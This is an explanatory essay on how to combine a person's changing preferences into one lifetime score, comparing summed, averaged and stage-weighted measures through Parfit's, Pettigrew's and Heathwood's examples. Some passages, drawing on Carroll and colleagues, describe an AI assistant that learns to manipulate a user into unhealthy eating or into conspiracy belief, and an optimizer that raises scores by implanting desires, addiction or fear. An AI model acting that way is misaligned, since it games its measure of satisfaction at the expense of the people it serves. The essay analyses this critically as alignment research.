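# Combining the preferences a person has at different times into one score

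## Why is it hard to say what a person with changing preferences wants?

People's preferences change, so an outcome that suits someone at thirty may not suit the same person at sixty. Philosophers and economists have looked for ways to combine the preferences a person holds at different times into one judgement of how well an outcome serves that person. Making choices with someone's whole life in mind requires such a judgement, whether the chooser is that person, a government or a computer program designed to give people what they want. The judgement is hardest to make when the choice itself will change what the person prefers.

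The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes such a choice in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Aneri has been offered a place on a police training programme and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her, since it mostly means following protocols but leaves a little room for initiative. Police work leaves almost none, so she would find it frustrating with her present values. But she knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones.

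Later in the book, Pettigrew assigns numbers to the case. For illustration, he makes the eventual gain much larger than "very slightly" implies. A higher number means that Aneri values the life more at that time.

| | Before the choice | At the choice | Years into the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life as a police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Life as a conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the first two columns, one woman, Aneri, compares two careers and prefers conservation. The last column is odder because it contains two versions of her who cannot both exist: a police officer who rates her life at 18 and a conservation officer who rates hers at 6.

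Today, Aneri wants the conservation job. If she becomes a police officer, she will presumably say that she wants to be in the police. Both answers would be sincere, and each would be correct about its own time. Asking what she *really* wants does not help, because we would still have to choose whether to ask her now or later.

A stage of a person is that person during one period of life, together with the preferences they hold then (philosophers also write "self" or "time-slice"). Aneri's past and present stages agree, but those of Blandine, another of Pettigrew's examples, do not. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost the desire completely and committed to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. If her longest-held preference decided the matter, she should join the band even though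 she no longer wants to.

### Preference, satisfaction and utility

Here, preferring one outcome to another means wanting it more. A preference is satisfied to the extent that the world is as the person wants it to be, which is different from the person feeling pleasure. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference with a man who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never finds out, his state of mind is the same as if they had been honest, but he hasn't got what he wanted. Parfit also imagines a parent who tried hard to give his children a good start and now lives in exile, out of contact with them. One child has a mental breakdown and another becomes a petty thief, partly because of the parent's mistakes. None of this affects how the exile feels, but his desire to be a successful parent is still unfulfilled.

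Some limit on which desires count seems necessary. Suppose someone meets a sick stranger, wants him to recover, and then forgets the meeting. Years later, the stranger recovers. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes life go better for the person who wanted it, and he turns to a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life.

Such desires differ in scope. A local preference concerns what happens at or near one moment, such as a wish for a quiet shift tonight. A whole-life preference (Parfit calls it "global") concerns one's life, or a part of it, considered as a whole, such as the exile's wish to have been a good parent. Whole-life preferences, including Blandine's wish for a life in music, take a longer view, but people still hold them at particular times and can lose them.

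Utility is a number that records how much someone values an outcome. As Pettigrew explains, it works like temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same facts with different zeros and different units. Double every entry in Aneri's table and add one, and the values 2, 6 and 18 become 5, 13 and 37. The new numbers are just as good as the old ones. It therefore means nothing to call 18 "three times as much" as 6, since 37 is not three times 13. Differences fare better: the step from 6 to 18 is three times the step from 2 to 6, and the step from 13 to 37 is three times the step from 5 to 13. (All this takes for granted that one scale fits every stage of Aneri's life, which some philosophers deny.)

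Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, combines these numbers with probabilities. For each act, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the act with the highest total. This calculation requires a single set of utilities, but Aneri has at least two.

Pettigrew thinks that changes in a person's beliefs over a lifetime don't cause the same trouble as changes in preferences. When someone decides for a group, the others have grounds for complaint if she relies on her own preferences. They have none if she relies on her own best estimate of the facts after taking their evidence into account, because everyone's beliefs are meant to describe the world correctly.

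### Might one lasting preference lie underneath?

Some changes of preference are only apparent. In an example from Pettigrew, a man enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate ice cream at the start of the week, but by Friday he enjoys the chocolate more. If a friend asks him on Monday which flavour to deliver on Friday, he should say chocolate. His preferences at different times don't conflict, because all week he values the pleasure of eating, and only the source of that pleasure changes. The same point underlies a joke by Pettigrew's brother, who said he didn't want to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it.

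This approach is hard to apply to Aneri. The man values the pleasure of eating throughout, but it is hard to name anything Aneri values throughout, unless it is getting whatever she prefers at the time. If that were her constant aim, she would have to join the police, and make any other change in herself, however drastic, that would get her more of what she then wanted. Pettigrew objects that this gives too little weight to her present values. Someone willing to give up any value for one that is easier to satisfy hardly seems to hold values at all. The opposite policy, always following the preferences of her present self, is also flawed because it would lock her into her current outlook.

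A person's preferences about their own preferences, called second-order preferences, can sometimes settle what the person wants. For example, Giang, also from Pettigrew's book, values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. But many people can't settle the matter this way, because their second-order preferences change along with their first-order ones. A person may want no children and approve of wanting none, then become a parent, want children, and approve of that. Appealing to third-order preferences only postpones the problem.

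Another view is that some lives are in fact better than others and preferences are estimates of how good they are, so a change of preference is a change of opinion. Pettigrew grants that there are some facts about value, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But to settle these cases, there would also have to be a fact about whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much, which he finds very implausible.

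### Stages as something like separate people

If no single preference lasts through a person's whole life, it is natural to treat the person at different times as parties to a disagreement. Parfit's account of personal identity gives one reason to take this idea seriously. He argues that identity over time just consists in other relations, including psychological ones such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and continuing to hold a belief or desire. He denies that there is a further, deep fact of the kind most people assume, which would make any future person either them or someone else, with no middle ground.

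Connectedness means having these direct links, and it comes in degrees. A person today may have several thousand links to the same person yesterday, but far fewer to the same person twenty years ago. Continuity joins the distant parts of a life through an overlapping chain of strong connections between each day and the next. Parfit argues that continuity cannot be all that matters. A person could gradually lose every present memory and every present love without breaking the chain, and would still have good reason to dread the loss. In the same way, someone who strongly wants to achieve certain things has reason to regret a future in which other wants have replaced those.

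Parfit, in *Later selves and moral principles*, an essay that preceded the book, compares a person with a nation. It may be unclear whether a nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once historians know how far its people and political system continued, they have nothing left to discover. The essay also describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and in middle age he does ask.

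Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her cynical husband cannot release her from it. His case differs from that of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him a cigarette, however much he begs. The friend can refuse because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement, but the husband's judgement is sound. Parfit claims that his view of identity makes the wife's attitude more plausible, but denies that the view entails it.

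Pettigrew makes the thought more practical by treating the person as a corporate body whose members are the past, present and future selves. He treats Aneri's problem as one of combining the members' attitudes, much as one might pool the forecasts of climate scientists or the votes of citizens. In a shorter account, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes the present self as the member who holds the power to decide and will soon hand it on. That power brings something like a duty to the others. The selves need not be literally different people, as long as they want different things and are subject to the same decision.

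The comparison with a group fails in an important way because a person has no fixed set of selves. An electorate, by contrast, exists before the vote, and its members have their preferences whatever the result. As Pettigrew notes, each possible course of Aneri's life contains the same past and present selves but different future ones, and her decision helps determine which future selves exist and what they want.

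A person's future self may regret the choice that produced it. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write the novel she has been planning for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above the level of the book, and she will wish she had not bothered. If she does not write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had, because she will know the book would have met them. She cannot settle the matter by deferring to her future self, since either future self would wish she had chosen differently.

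### When someone else can choose the stages

Aneri's values change as a side effect of her career. An optimizer, which is a human or artificial agent that picks whichever action scores highest on some measure, can change a person's values as a means to a higher score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a woman called Alice. For her health, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. So far this is the same problem as the Russian couple's, and the assistant has done nothing to cause the change in what Alice wants.

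In the second version of the story, the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learns that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her in a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

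The final Alice wants to eat this way without guilt, and she does, so her preferences really are satisfied. The deceived man, by contrast, is content only because of what he does not know. The problem in Alice's case is how she came to have her preferences, not a confusion of pleasure with satisfaction.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy for an AI system is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In their simplest example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob currently wants never to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later stopped believing.

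Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of the example can also describe a different story, in which the influence looks desirable. For example, a music teacher who wins over a reluctant pupil might fit the same numbers. So a list of what each stage wants, and how strongly, may not be enough to show which stage to trust, or whether to disregard the believer's preferences as a product of the system's influence. If an optimizer's score counts future stages at all, whether by adding up their satisfaction, averaging it over time or weighting their evaluations, the optimizer can look for the future stages that are easiest to please and bring those about.

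## What are the three ways of scoring, and when do they disagree?

There are three ways to combine a person's preferences from every stage of life into one score. The first adds up the person's satisfaction over the whole life, the second averages it over the years, and the third takes a weighted average of the ratings the person would give the outcome at each stage. An invented life shows how each works.

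A woman's adult life lasts forty years. For the first ten, the world is nearly as she wants it, and her satisfaction is 9 each year. For the other thirty, her satisfaction is 5 each year. These figures are illustrative and, like Aneri's, assume that the same scale applies in every year.

Let n be the number of stages, dᵢ the length of stage i in years, and sᵢ her satisfaction in each year of that stage. Multiplying each stage's length by its yearly satisfaction and adding the results gives the summed score:

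summed score = d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ

With two stages, that is (10 × 9) + (30 × 5) = 240. Dividing by the total length gives the time-averaged score:

time-averaged score = (d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ) ÷ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here it is 240 ÷ 40 = 6.

The stage-weighted score needs different ingredients. Let Uᵢ be stage i's evaluation of the whole outcome, and aᵢ the weight that this evaluation gets. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and all the weights sum to one:

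stage-weighted score = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

This score depends on how the woman rates the forty years as a whole, which we can't work out from her yearly satisfaction. Suppose that her preferences never change, and that at both stages she rates this life at 6. If the first stage has weight a and the second has weight 1 − a, the score is 6a + 6(1 − a) = 6. The weights make no difference because the two ratings are the same. We chose the rating of 6 to match the time average. If the ten good years meant enough to her, she might rate the life at 8, and its time-averaged score would still be 6.

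### Who defends each score

The summed score is a simplified version of what Parfit calls a Summative theory in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Such a theory assigns a positive number to each of a person's fulfilled desires and a negative number to each unfulfilled one. More intense desires get larger numbers, and the total shows how well the person's life goes for her.

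The symbols dᵢ and sᵢ are a reconstruction. Parfit counts desires one at a time, so a longer period usually contributes more because it contains more desires. On one version of the theory, the number assigned to a desire may also depend on how long the person had it, and he thinks this dependence may be a weakness. He rejects Summative theories partly because enough years that are barely worth living would outweigh fifty superb ones. He finds it more plausible to judge a life by whole-life preferences.

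Parfit also thinks that a theory of this kind should consider the preferences a person would have had if she had chosen differently. In his example, someone can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would not regret either choice. Parfit concludes that reading gives this person the better evening if he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone to the party. The summed score extends this comparison to whole lives by rating each possible life by the preferences the person would have while living it, and then comparing the totals.

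Adding has many defenders, although most of them add up well-being in some sense other than satisfied preferences. Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, for instance, add up pleasure. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, calls adding the most popular way to get from how well someone is doing at each time to how well her life goes. John Broome, in his book *Weighing Lives*, adds up well-being, whatever it consists of. As Cullity (2005) explains in a review, Broome sets zero at the level where living on would be neither better nor worse for the person. Broome offers the sum only as a "default theory" and points out several places where it might need revising.

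The psychologist Daniel Kahneman comes closest to defending the time-averaged score. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) defines a person's happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad each moment is. In the same paper, he values a single episode by the integral of how good or bad its moments are, which is the continuous form of a sum. But he measures the quality of experience, so being deceived would not lower the score of Parfit's deceived man.

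Kahneman and Riis propose a measure closer to preferences in *Living, and thinking about it*. They suggest asking people at many moments whether they want their current situation to continue or feel impatient for it to end. They think the average answer over a long period would be "an appealing measure" of well-being, but concede that it is far from perfect because people's answers also depend on what they expect to happen next.

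These proposals are meant for measuring periods of life, often to compare groups of people, and the choice between adding and averaging hardly matters for that purpose. In one study that Kahneman and Riis describe, 1,018 working women in Texas divided the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each from 0 to 6. Enjoyment averaged 4.68 in episodes with friends and 2.15 when the only activity was dealing with the boss. The women's days were about equally long, so adding up each woman's enjoyment over the day would rank them in much the same order as averaging it.

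Defenders of a time average as the measure of a whole life are much harder to find. Raibley mentions averaging only in passing, but he reports a common judgement that seems to favour it, which psychologists call the "James Dean effect". Many people think that adding pleasant but mediocre years to a triumphant life can make it worse, and such years would lower its average. But someone who cared only about the high point of a life, or about how it ended, might say the same. Bradley replies that Dean's short life makes a better story than a longer one would have, but that this has nothing to do with which life would have been better for Dean.

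Neither Parfit nor Pettigrew proposes the time-averaged score. Parfit contrasts sums with whole-life preferences, and Pettigrew averages over selves, not years. The stage-weighted score is Pettigrew's. He applies it to each possible course of events, and the weights may differ from one course to another. An act's score is then its expected utility, with probabilities taken from the person's present beliefs. In a review of the published book, Burri (2022) notes that, on Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights sum to one. Pettigrew also discusses which weights are reasonable and why one should average at all, but he presents that advice as something short of a rational requirement.

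### What each stage judges

Mathematically, the time average is a special case of the weighted average, in which each stage's weight equals its share of the total length and its rating covers only its own years. In the example, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, the ratings are 9 and 5, and the result is (1/4 × 9) + (3/4 × 5) = 6.

This takes two changes to Pettigrew's rule. The first weights each stage by its duration. Pettigrew asks at the start of his book whether a person's most enduring values should decide, but his rule leaves that open. The second, more important change is to what the stages rate. For Pettigrew, each stage assigns a utility to an act together with everything that would happen if the person chose it, including events long before or after that stage.

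Before Aneri takes either job, she rates a life in the police at 2 and a life in conservation at 6. Pettigrew's rule includes both ratings, with whatever weight her present stage has. Under the other two scores, her present stage contributes only her satisfaction with the present, which is the same whichever job she is about to start and so adds the same amount to both totals. Under those scores, her preference for conservation therefore matters only if she still holds it when she is doing the job.

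Past stages have even less influence if each stage rates only its own period. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but no decision she makes today can change how satisfied she was during those years, so her past stages' ratings have no effect on whether she studies physics. If each stage rates the whole outcome, her past stages can still prefer the band, and someone then has to decide how much weight to give that preference.

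One version of Parfit's Summative theory counts only people's desires, at each time, about their state of mind at that time. The summed score resembles this version in matching each desire with its own moment. Another version is broader and counts any desire about one's own life, whenever it is fulfilled or frustrated. Suppose that the mistakes of Parfit's exiled parent ruin his children's lives only after his death. Parfit argues that a defender of the broader version should say that the parent still had a worse life. Yearly satisfaction figures that stop at the parent's death could not record this.

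The sum and the average also leave out the order of events. If the woman in the example lives through the thirty middling years first and the ten good ones last, the sum is still 240 and the average is still 6. Kahneman and Riis think this is right. They imagine a woman of sixty who was much happier in one of two decades, her thirties or her forties, and see no compelling reason why her life as a whole should be better if the happier decade came second. They suggest that order seems to matter partly because people confuse events with their effects. A game of tennis is less enjoyable straight after a big lunch, for example, but the lower rating of the game already reflects that.

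Other philosophers think that order matters in its own right. Franz Brentano held that a life that improves is better than one that declines. Cullity suggests that Nelson Mandela's life went better for him because he triumphed over his imprisonment, even though his years on Robben Island were bad. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life need not equal the sum of the well-being at its moments. We can use the stage-weighted score without settling this dispute. If a stage wants her life to improve over time, she can rate an improving life more highly, and if she doesn't care about order, it won't affect her ratings.

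### When a choice changes the length of a life

Let D be the total length of the life. By definition, the summed score is D times the time-averaged score. If every option gives a life of the same length, D is the same for all of them, so the option with the highest average also has the highest sum. For example, forty years at 7 has both a higher sum than the original forty years (280 against 240) and a higher average (7 against 6).

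The two scores can part when a choice changes D. Suppose that another option would give the woman sixty years at 5.

| Life | Summed score | Time-averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years at 9, then 30 years at 5 | 240 | 6 |
| 40 years at 7 | 280 | 7 |
| 60 years at 5 | 300 | 5 |

The sixty-year life is the best of the three by the summed score and the worst by the time-averaged score. Its summed score is the highest only because of its length, since she is never more satisfied in it than in the worst years of the original life.

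An extra year raises the summed score if satisfaction in that year is above zero, but it raises the time-averaged score only if satisfaction is above the average so far. The original life averages 6, so the two scores disagree about adding any year between 0 and 6, and the width of that range depends on where zero is. A sixty-year life at a constant level has a higher sum than the original life's 240 if that level is above 4, but a higher average only if it is above 6.

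Health economists make this kind of trade when they measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply years of life by the quality of health during them. Kahneman and Riis give the example of judging ten years on dialysis to be worth eight years in perfect health. If a year in perfect health scores 1, a year on dialysis must score 0.8, so that both sums come to 8. The averages are 0.8 for dialysis and 1 for perfect health, so someone who compared averages would prefer the eight healthy years.

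The disagreement reverses when scores are below zero. In an experiment that Kahneman and Riis recount, people held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. The experimenters then asked which trial they would rather repeat. Kahneman and Riis call the longer trial clearly worse because it contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

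A sum supports their view, but an average does not. Suppose each of the first 60 seconds rates −8 and each of the last 30 rates −6. The longer trial lowers the sum from −480 to −660 but raises the average from −8 to about −7.3. Kahneman and Riis think people choose the longer trial because they judge a remembered episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, not because they average over time. But anyone who did use a time average would also choose the longer trial, which Kahneman and Riis regard as a mistake.

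Broome observes in *The value of living longer* that looking at separate times misses how long a person lives. If two people have the same constant level of well-being but one lives twice as long, they look equally well off at any moment when both are alive. Broome takes it as intuitive that the longer life is better. The summed score also ranks the longer life higher if the constant level is above zero, because doubling the length doubles the score. The time-averaged score is the same for both lives.

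The stage-weighted score of a longer life could be higher or lower, depending on whether the person wants a longer life at each stage. Extra years may add new stages, but the weights must still sum to one, so any weight given to the new stages must come from the others. If the woman in the example wants above all to live long, and so would rate a life of sixty years at 5 as an 8 at every stage, that life scores 8 whatever the weights, whereas it would score 4 if she rated it 4 at every stage.

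For the same reason, the stage-weighted score can disagree with the other two even when all the options are equally long. Forty years at 7 has a higher sum and a higher average than the original life. But if the woman cares a great deal about having ten extraordinary years, she may rate the steadier life at only 5 throughout. The original life, at 6, then scores higher whatever the weights.

If her preferences change with age, which life scores higher can depend on the weights. Suppose she would rate the steadier life at 3 during her first ten years and at 8 during the other thirty, and would still rate the original life at 6 throughout. With equal weights, the steadier life scores 5.5, so the original life wins. With weights in proportion to time, the steadier life scores (1/4 × 3) + (3/4 × 8) = 6.75 and wins.

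## What goes wrong when satisfaction is added up?

The summed score is a simplified form of the Summative theory, which Parfit describes and rejects. That theory adds a person's fulfilled desires and subtracts her unfulfilled ones, weighting each by its intensity. On this theory, the best life for her is the one with the highest total among all the lives open to her, where each life's total is based on the desires she would have in that life.

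Suppose a woman takes up running and comes to want to finish a marathon, with intensity 5, and to finish it in under four hours, with intensity 3. She finishes in five hours, so running contributes 5 − 3 = 2 to her total. If she had never taken it up, she would have had neither desire and the contribution would have been 0, so by this measure running was good for her.

When satisfaction is added up, an optimizer can raise a person's total by giving her a new desire and then fulfilling it, because a desire she doesn't have counts for nothing. This wouldn't work if, as some philosophers hold, creating a desire and satisfying it adds nothing to a life.

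### The morning injection

In the first of his two counterexamples, Parfit tells someone who accepts a Summative theory that he is about to make her life go better. He will inject her with an addictive drug that will make her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire itself nor the injection and its after-effects will be pleasant or painful. The desire would become extremely painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour, but Parfit will give her enough of the drug to prevent this. She will spend the rest of each day as she does now.

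Parfit supposes that she would rather not become addicted, and that she would always regret it if he addicted her. But her reasons would not be very strong: she might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and carrying supplies everywhere, as a diabetic does, would be a minor nuisance. Her desire for the drug each morning could be far stronger. On this theory, the long series of intense fulfilled desires outweighs her one weak unfulfilled desire (at first not to become an addict, later to be cured), so Parfit would have done her a favour. He finds this implausible, and thinks that people can agree with him without believing that only pleasure matters.

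The woman's forty years sum to 240. If the injections add 3 to each year and her wish to be cured takes away 1, she gains 2 a year and her sum rises to 320. This example requires her yearly satisfaction to be a total with no upper limit. One of her best years rises from 9 to 11, although nothing she wanted before has improved.

The case shows how an optimizer could raise a person's sum by creating strong desires that are easy to fulfil. Serving the desires she already has may be much harder. Raising her thirty middling years from 5 to 9 might take a different job and better health, and it would bring her sum to 360. A drug that added 5 a year and still took away 1 would bring it to 400.

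The easiest desires to fulfil are those that are already fulfilled. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Chris Heathwood (2019) adapts an example from Fred Feldman in which Lois, showing some children round a museum, overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. Naturally, she wants this not to happen to her. If the strength of a desire depends on what she would pay or give up for it, this may be her strongest desire of the day, and nobody has to do anything to fulfil it. Heathwood thinks that overhearing the remark does Lois no good at all. But a theory that measured desires this way would count it as a very large benefit, and an optimizer could raise her score by telling her about disasters that are not going to happen.

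### The long drab life

Parfit's second counterexample is a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality and an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living. During the fifty years he would be very happy, accomplish a lot, help others and have plenty of love. The long life would contain nothing bad, but it would have only a few small pleasures each day.

The fifty years contain a very large but finite sum of fulfilled desires. Each day of the long life adds a little more, so its total will be higher if it lasts long enough. If the excellent years score 10 each, they come to 500, and a life at 0.1 a year exceeds that after 5,000 years. Parfit does not believe that the long life would be better. He compares the case with what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be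 better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

To maximize the sum, an optimizer would prolong life at any satisfaction level above zero. The woman in the example would score 400 if she lived for 400 years at 1, more than she would from her original life or from forty years of addiction. The result depends heavily on where zero is set, because a year just below it lowers the sum.

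An optimizer could also combine the two strategies. Extra years at −1 lower the sum, but an addiction that adds 2 a year raises each of them to 1, so prolonging the life then increases the sum.

| What the optimizer does | Calculation | Summed score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her life as it was | (10 × 9) + (30 × 5) | 240 |
| Addicts her to the drug | 240 + (40 × 2) | 320 |
| Replaces her life with 400 years at 1 | 400 × 1 | 400 |
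| Addicts her throughout those 400 years | 400 × (1 + 2) | 1,200 |

### Ignoring unwanted desires

Parfit argues that a natural fix, ignoring the morning desires because the addict would prefer not to have them, has an absurd result. His argument depends on his view that an experience is painful because the person having it wants it to stop. As evidence, he mentions drugs that we would call effective painkillers, even though people who take them say that their sensations are the same but that they no longer dislike them.

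Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't dislike the state, it wouldn't be painful. The repaired theory would therefore ignore this desire and imply that great pain cannot be bad for her.

*An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (Heathwood 2020) points out that Parfit relies on his account of pain here without comment. Someone who thinks that pain is a distinctive kind of feeling could answer that the sufferer has no reason to want to lose the desire, because losing it would leave the pain in place. But even if this answer works, an optimizer could get around the repair by using a drug that also makes the addict pleased to have her morning desires. The repaired theory would then count those desires, and since she would no longer wish for a cure, her sum would rise from 320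 to 360.

### Counting only whole-life preferences

Parfit allows that some other revision might succeed, but he thinks it simpler to count only whole-life preferences, which he calls the Global version of the theory. The addict's only preferences that count are her preference not to become addicted and her later preference to be cured. Parfit says we can leave out her morning desires because she has already taken them into account. When she refused the drug, she knew she would want an injection every day and would get one, and she still preferred to be without it. The Global theory also fits his view of the drab life, because he would probably prefer the fifty excellent years whichever life he led.

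The theory has difficulties even without an optimizer. Heathwood complains that Parfit never makes clear which preferences are global. As a young man, Parfit hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires are bigger than that, but it isn't about his whole life. To include it, the definition has to cover desires about a part of life considered as a whole. But the addict can surely consider this morning's injection as a whole, so the definition seems to count her morning desires as global too.

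In another of Heathwood's examples, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. A woman can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill only her, and she heroically does so. She preferred this outcome, but it was surely not the best one for her. A Summative theory can explain why, because by dying she loses everything she would have wanted and got in the rest of her life. This explanation seems unavailable if we appeal to whole-life preferences instead.

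Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, points out that young children cannot evaluate their lives as a whole, and objects that a theory based on such evaluations would imply that nothing can go better or worse for them. A person's early childhood would then affect her lifetime score only if she came to care about it later.

### When the optimizer changes the whole-life preference too

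Parfit says that in countless cases like the addiction, one life contains more fulfilled local desires, but the person would prefer the other life "whichever way his actual life goes". This condition matters because people often resist changes that they are later glad of. The addict, however, rejects the drug beforehand and regrets it afterwards, so she has the same whole-life preference in both possible lives. If an optimizer changes only what she wants each morning, it does not make her life better under the Global theory, because she would still rather not be addicted, however many injections it supplies.

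But Parfit stipulates that she keeps her regret, and an optimizer could remove it. Suppose the drug makes her see her addiction as the best thing in her life. Her preference now depends on which life she leads, so Parfit's condition no longer holds. His rule for such conflicts is that the better alternative is the one in which the person would have the strongest preferences fulfilled. He uses it to compare an evening with *King Lear* and an evening at a party. If she would be mildly glad to have avoided the drug, an optimizer could make the rule favour the drug by making her overjoyed to have taken it.

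Heathwood describes a more thorough change. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to her. She could never return to her old life, which is decent but has its share of disappointments. She would also get a "complacency pill", which would gradually make her want her new life and stop missing what she left behind. As a result, the new life would fulfil far more of her desires than the old one.

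Heathwood suspects that very few people who are attached to their lives would even consider this offer, and he says he wouldn't either. Yet he believes he would be better off accepting it. He denies that turning down a better life is always irrational, so he doesn't have to conclude that he is being foolish. An optimizer, however, always takes the action with the highest score, so it would give him the pill.

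Heathwood shows that if we judge both lives by the desires the person actually has, the verdict depends on which life she ends up living. If she declined the offer, the new life would have been worse for her than the old one. If she accepted, the desires she acquired would become her actual desires, and the new life would count as better. By this standard, an optimizer that slipped her the pill without asking would have done her good.

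A person can also face a choice that they would regret either way. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't. Pettigrew's novelist Cheragh is in the same position. Bykvist answers that what counts is "how you feel about a life when you are actually leading it", not how you would have felt about a life you never led. This is a reasonable way to settle the marriage case, but it doesn't solve the problem of the complacency pill, because a person who has taken the pill feels very good about the life she is leading.

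One could instead turn Parfit's phrase into a strict condition, on which a change counts as an improvement only if the person would prefer it whichever way her life went. That would exclude the drug that makes the addict overjoyed, because if she had not taken it, she would still reject it. Parfit does not propose this condition, and it would also exclude many other changes. If Aneri would prefer whichever career she had taken up, neither would count as better for her than the other. An optimizer could also meet the condition by first spending a year persuading the woman that addiction is desirable, so that she would prefer the drug whether or not she then took it.

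A person's preferences may mislead even when they agree in both lives. Suppose someone would prefer to be married whether or not he married, but would hate his life if he married and love it if he didn't. His preferences make marriage the better option, but his feelings about each life make it the bad one. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us.

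Plant argues that whole-life preferences are in one way easier to exploit than local ones. He sees no real difference between the Global theory and the life satisfaction theory, which says that a person's well-being consists in her own judgement of how her life is going. In his example, a man decides that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, so he concludes that his life could not be going better. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, and concludes that his life could not be going worse. According to the theory, he is right both times, although only his opinion has changed.

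It would follow that anyone can have the best possible life by wanting what she already has. The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to prevent such results by requiring the judgement to be informed and autonomous, which excludes manipulation. Plant replies that these requirements leave people free to judge their lives by anything they like, including the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Few people could change what they care about so easily. But an optimizer that could change it for them would need to do so only once, whereas it would have to supply the drug every morning. Sumner's autonomy requirement would forbid the optimizer to manipulate people, if we could tell which influences are manipulative.

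### Is the addict really worse off?

Heathwood defends adding up, and he thinks the addiction case may not be possible. Every morning the addict strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it, and still wants it while it happens, so Heathwood finds it hard to imagine that she would feel no pleasure. Parfit's own account makes this even harder to imagine, because it implies that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it.

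If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Heathwood sees nothing bad in them. He compares Parfit to a friend who introduces someone to a healthy food that she comes to crave and can have every day. He says that calling this an addiction biases our judgement, since psychologists use the word for conditions that cause significant distress or harm. The woman still wishes she were not addicted. Heathwood likens this wish to an aversion to innocent pleasures left by a severe religious upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, but someone who can't should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration.

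This is a good defence of Parfit's case, in which the rest of the woman's life goes on as before. But an optimizer would have no reason to leave it alone. If a second drug added 6 a year but left her too listless for friendships that had been adding 4, taking it would still raise the sum. Recommending a new food is harmless partly because the friend who does so isn't trying to replace everything else she likes.

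In his 2019 paper, Heathwood also argues that only one kind of desire, which he calls genuine attraction, bears on how well someone's life goes. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, in which Gosling badly wants to go for a walk in the country when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance asking for company. With a sinking heart, Gosling goes to see the acquaintance. He wanted to go in the sense that he chose to, but in another sense he didn't want to at all, because only the walk appealed to him. Heathwood calls the first kind of desire behavioural, meaning a disposition to act whose strength depends on what the person would choose. The strength of a genuine attraction is the degree to which the thing appeals to the person.

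The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but gets nothing out of it. Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict, as described, is probably like him. If she takes the drug only from compulsion, her morning desires add nothing to the sum, and the counterexample fails. If the drug does appeal to her, Heathwood accepts that Parfit has benefited her.

Heathwood's proposal would stop an optimizer from raising the score in the easiest ways, by creating compulsions or by mentioning dinosaurs to Lois, who knows she is in no danger and feels nothing about it. But he also says that if she came to believe she might be in danger, she would care intensely, and satisfying her desire would then benefit her. An optimizer could therefore still raise the score by frightening her with a threat that never arrives, as long as the benefit outweighed the misery of being afraid.

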